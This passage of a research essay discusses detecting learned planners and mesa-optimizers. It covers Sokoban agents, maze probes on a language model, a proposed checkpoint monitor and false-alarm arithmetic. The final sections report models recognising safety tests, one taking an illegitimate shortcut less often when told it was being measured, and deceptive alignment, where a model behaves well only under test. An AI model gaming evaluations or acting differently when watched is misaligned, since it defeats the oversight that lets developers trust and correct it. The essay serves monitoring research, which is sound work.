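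The Sokoban network is the best test so far. Taufeeque and colleagues say it proves that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and they have good evidence that it searches. Their evidence for an internal objective is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the nearest thing in this network is the strength of activity along a route, which Taufeeque and colleagues call only "sort of a value function".

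The network is a mesa-optimizer if the strength of a route counts as an explicit objective. The definition may instead require a separate score for each complete plan, and nobody has found such scores in the network. In 2023, Garriga-Alonso expected to find candidate plans and evaluations of them, but the later work found the plans without separate evaluations. Hubinger and colleagues said that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition. It seems fairest to call the network a learned planner that meets their definition on a loose reading.

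The network supports the claim that finding a search helps to find its objective. Training penalized every step, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length. Taufeeque and colleagues found this by studying how the network builds its plans. Its ordinary play would hardly reveal it, because the network usually takes short routes anyway. However, the difference is harmless, and the researchers already knew the goal of the game. Their network also had only 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model.

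### Probes for goals in a language-model agent

Arghal and colleagues looked for similar evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, a far larger model. They trained a probe to reconstruct the maze, one square at a time, from the model's activity just before it began its written reasoning. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model's position and the goal less than two squares from their true locations, even in the largest mazes.

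The researchers then checked the model's moves against the reconstructed mazes. On average, 82.5% of moves were the best available in the reconstruction. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% would have been correct in the reconstructed one. They infer that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal picture of the maze rather than the lack of a goal. This is plausible, but the real maze accounted for slightly more of the model's moves, about 87%. Some mistakes would also be correct in a distorted maze by chance, especially if the maze is open, where two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

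Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once:

| Moves the probe had to get right | Before written reasoning | After written reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

Random guessing is easy to beat, because a player heading for a far corner keeps repeating one or two moves. During reasoning, the next move became easier to read and longer sequences became harder, so a monitor could give different results for the same checkpoint depending on when it took its reading.

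Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This worked only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. The first is much like giving the model a different maze, and the second is much like giving it a different answer, so neither shows that the model uses the map or the plan that the probes read. The researchers agree that whether it does is still an open question. Their behavioural evidence that the model pursues the goal square is fairly good, but their evidence that it does so by internal planning is much weaker.

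### A monitor for successive checkpoints

Each of these tests can mislead on its own, so a monitor should combine several. At every checkpoint, researchers could measure:

- how much better the network performs with extra computation before it acts
- whether its choices change when an outcome loses its value and it gets no feedback
- how well newly trained probes predict its later actions, compared with probes that see only its input
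- how often it follows a different plan that the researchers write into its activity

The combination of results is more informative than any single score:

| Result at a checkpoint | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Only extra computation makes a difference | The network is fitting its input more closely or settling slowly on an answer |
| Only devaluation makes a difference | It predicts one step ahead, uses stored predictions or has learned a habit for each cue |
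| Probes predict later actions, but changing the plan does nothing | It holds information that it doesn't use, or the researchers changed the wrong activity |
| Changing the plan shifts the probabilities but rarely the action | It looks ahead but something overrules the result, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles |
| All four measures rise together | It has probably begun to plan, and researchers should look for the objective |

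Nobody appears to have applied all four tests throughout an agent's training. Bush and colleagues came closest. At each checkpoint of a Sokoban agent's training, they gave the agent extra computation and used probes on it.

The monitor would also have to start early. In the longer Sokoban run, ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have missed the onset of planning, because the first would have come at 200 million steps, after most of the benefit from extra time had appeared. Researchers could save more checkpoints near the beginning, but if a model trains in several stages, planning might begin or change during any stage.

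Before relying on the monitor, researchers would need to test it on networks that they know can plan and on similar ones that cannot. This would show how often it detects planning and how often it raises a false alarm.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that it detects 90% of dangerous mesa-optimizers and raises a false alarm for 5% of other networks, and that 1% of networks are dangerous mesa-optimizers. Of 10,000 networks, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 495 of the other 9,900. The share of alarms that are true is

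90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The result depends heavily on how common dangerous networks are:

| Share of networks that are dangerous | True alarms per 10,000 networks | False alarms per 10,000 networks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

An alarm that is correct 15% of the time could still justify a closer look, since it raises the probability of danger 15-fold. A second alarm, from a test with the same error rates, would raise that probability to 77% if the two tests' errors were independent. They probably would not be, because an unusual network could easily cause errors in both a probe and an intervention that rely on the same activity.

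Repeated testing makes at least one false alarm more likely. If researchers test 100 checkpoints of a safe network, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, researchers should wait until a change persists over several checkpoints before treating it as a warning.

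The more serious problem is that the monitor detects planning, while the developers want to know about dangerous objectives. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why planning may be common. They suppose that training selects the amount of search, x, that maximizes

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total amount of optimization that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. N is the number of situations the network has to handle, each of which needs its own policy. Training uses f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of search, and the rest go into tuning the network's responses to each situation.

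Suppose that each bit of search uses up 10 bits of training that could otherwise tune the network to particular situations. With five situations, each loses 10 / 5 = 2 bits of tuning and gains only 1 bit from search, so search is not worth learning. With 1,000 situations, each loses only 0.01 bits and still gains 1. The model suggests that varied training favours search, though Hubinger and colleagues stress that many of its assumptions are questionable. They also expect search to be more likely if a network can store intermediate results, and less likely if training penalizes long calculations.

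An agent trained on thousands of different tasks would therefore be likely to plan, whatever its objective. Suppose that 1% of such agents have a dangerous objective, and that the monitor flags 90% of these and 80% of the harmless ones, because most of them plan too. Of 10,000 agents, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 7,920 harmless ones. Only 1.1% of the flagged agents would be dangerous, compared with 1% of all agents, so a flag would be almost no evidence of danger. The onset of planning is a more useful warning in a narrow system that nobody expected to plan.

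### Models that already plan and suspect a test

The most capable language models are already past the onset of planning and routinely plan their actions in written reasoning. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have another AI model review both the reasoning and the actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

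One difficulty is that models increasingly recognize tests. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

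A small experiment suggests that telling a model its environment measures behaviour can greatly change how it acts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative and tested only one line in one artificial environment.

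A model that recognized a devaluation test could stop choosing the worthless outcome to pass the test, then act from habit in ordinary use. Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong objective behaves well during training and testing because doing so helps it pursue that objective later.

Probes and interventions are harder to fool because they do not depend only on the model's behavior. But researchers still have to run the model on some input, and a model that detects signs of a test may form a different plan than it would in real use. Researchers could compare its plans on test inputs with its plans on records of real tasks, and repeat the comparison at earlier checkpoints, from before the model learned to recognize tests. If the plans began to diverge at some checkpoint, that would be a more specific warning than the fact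 that the model plans.
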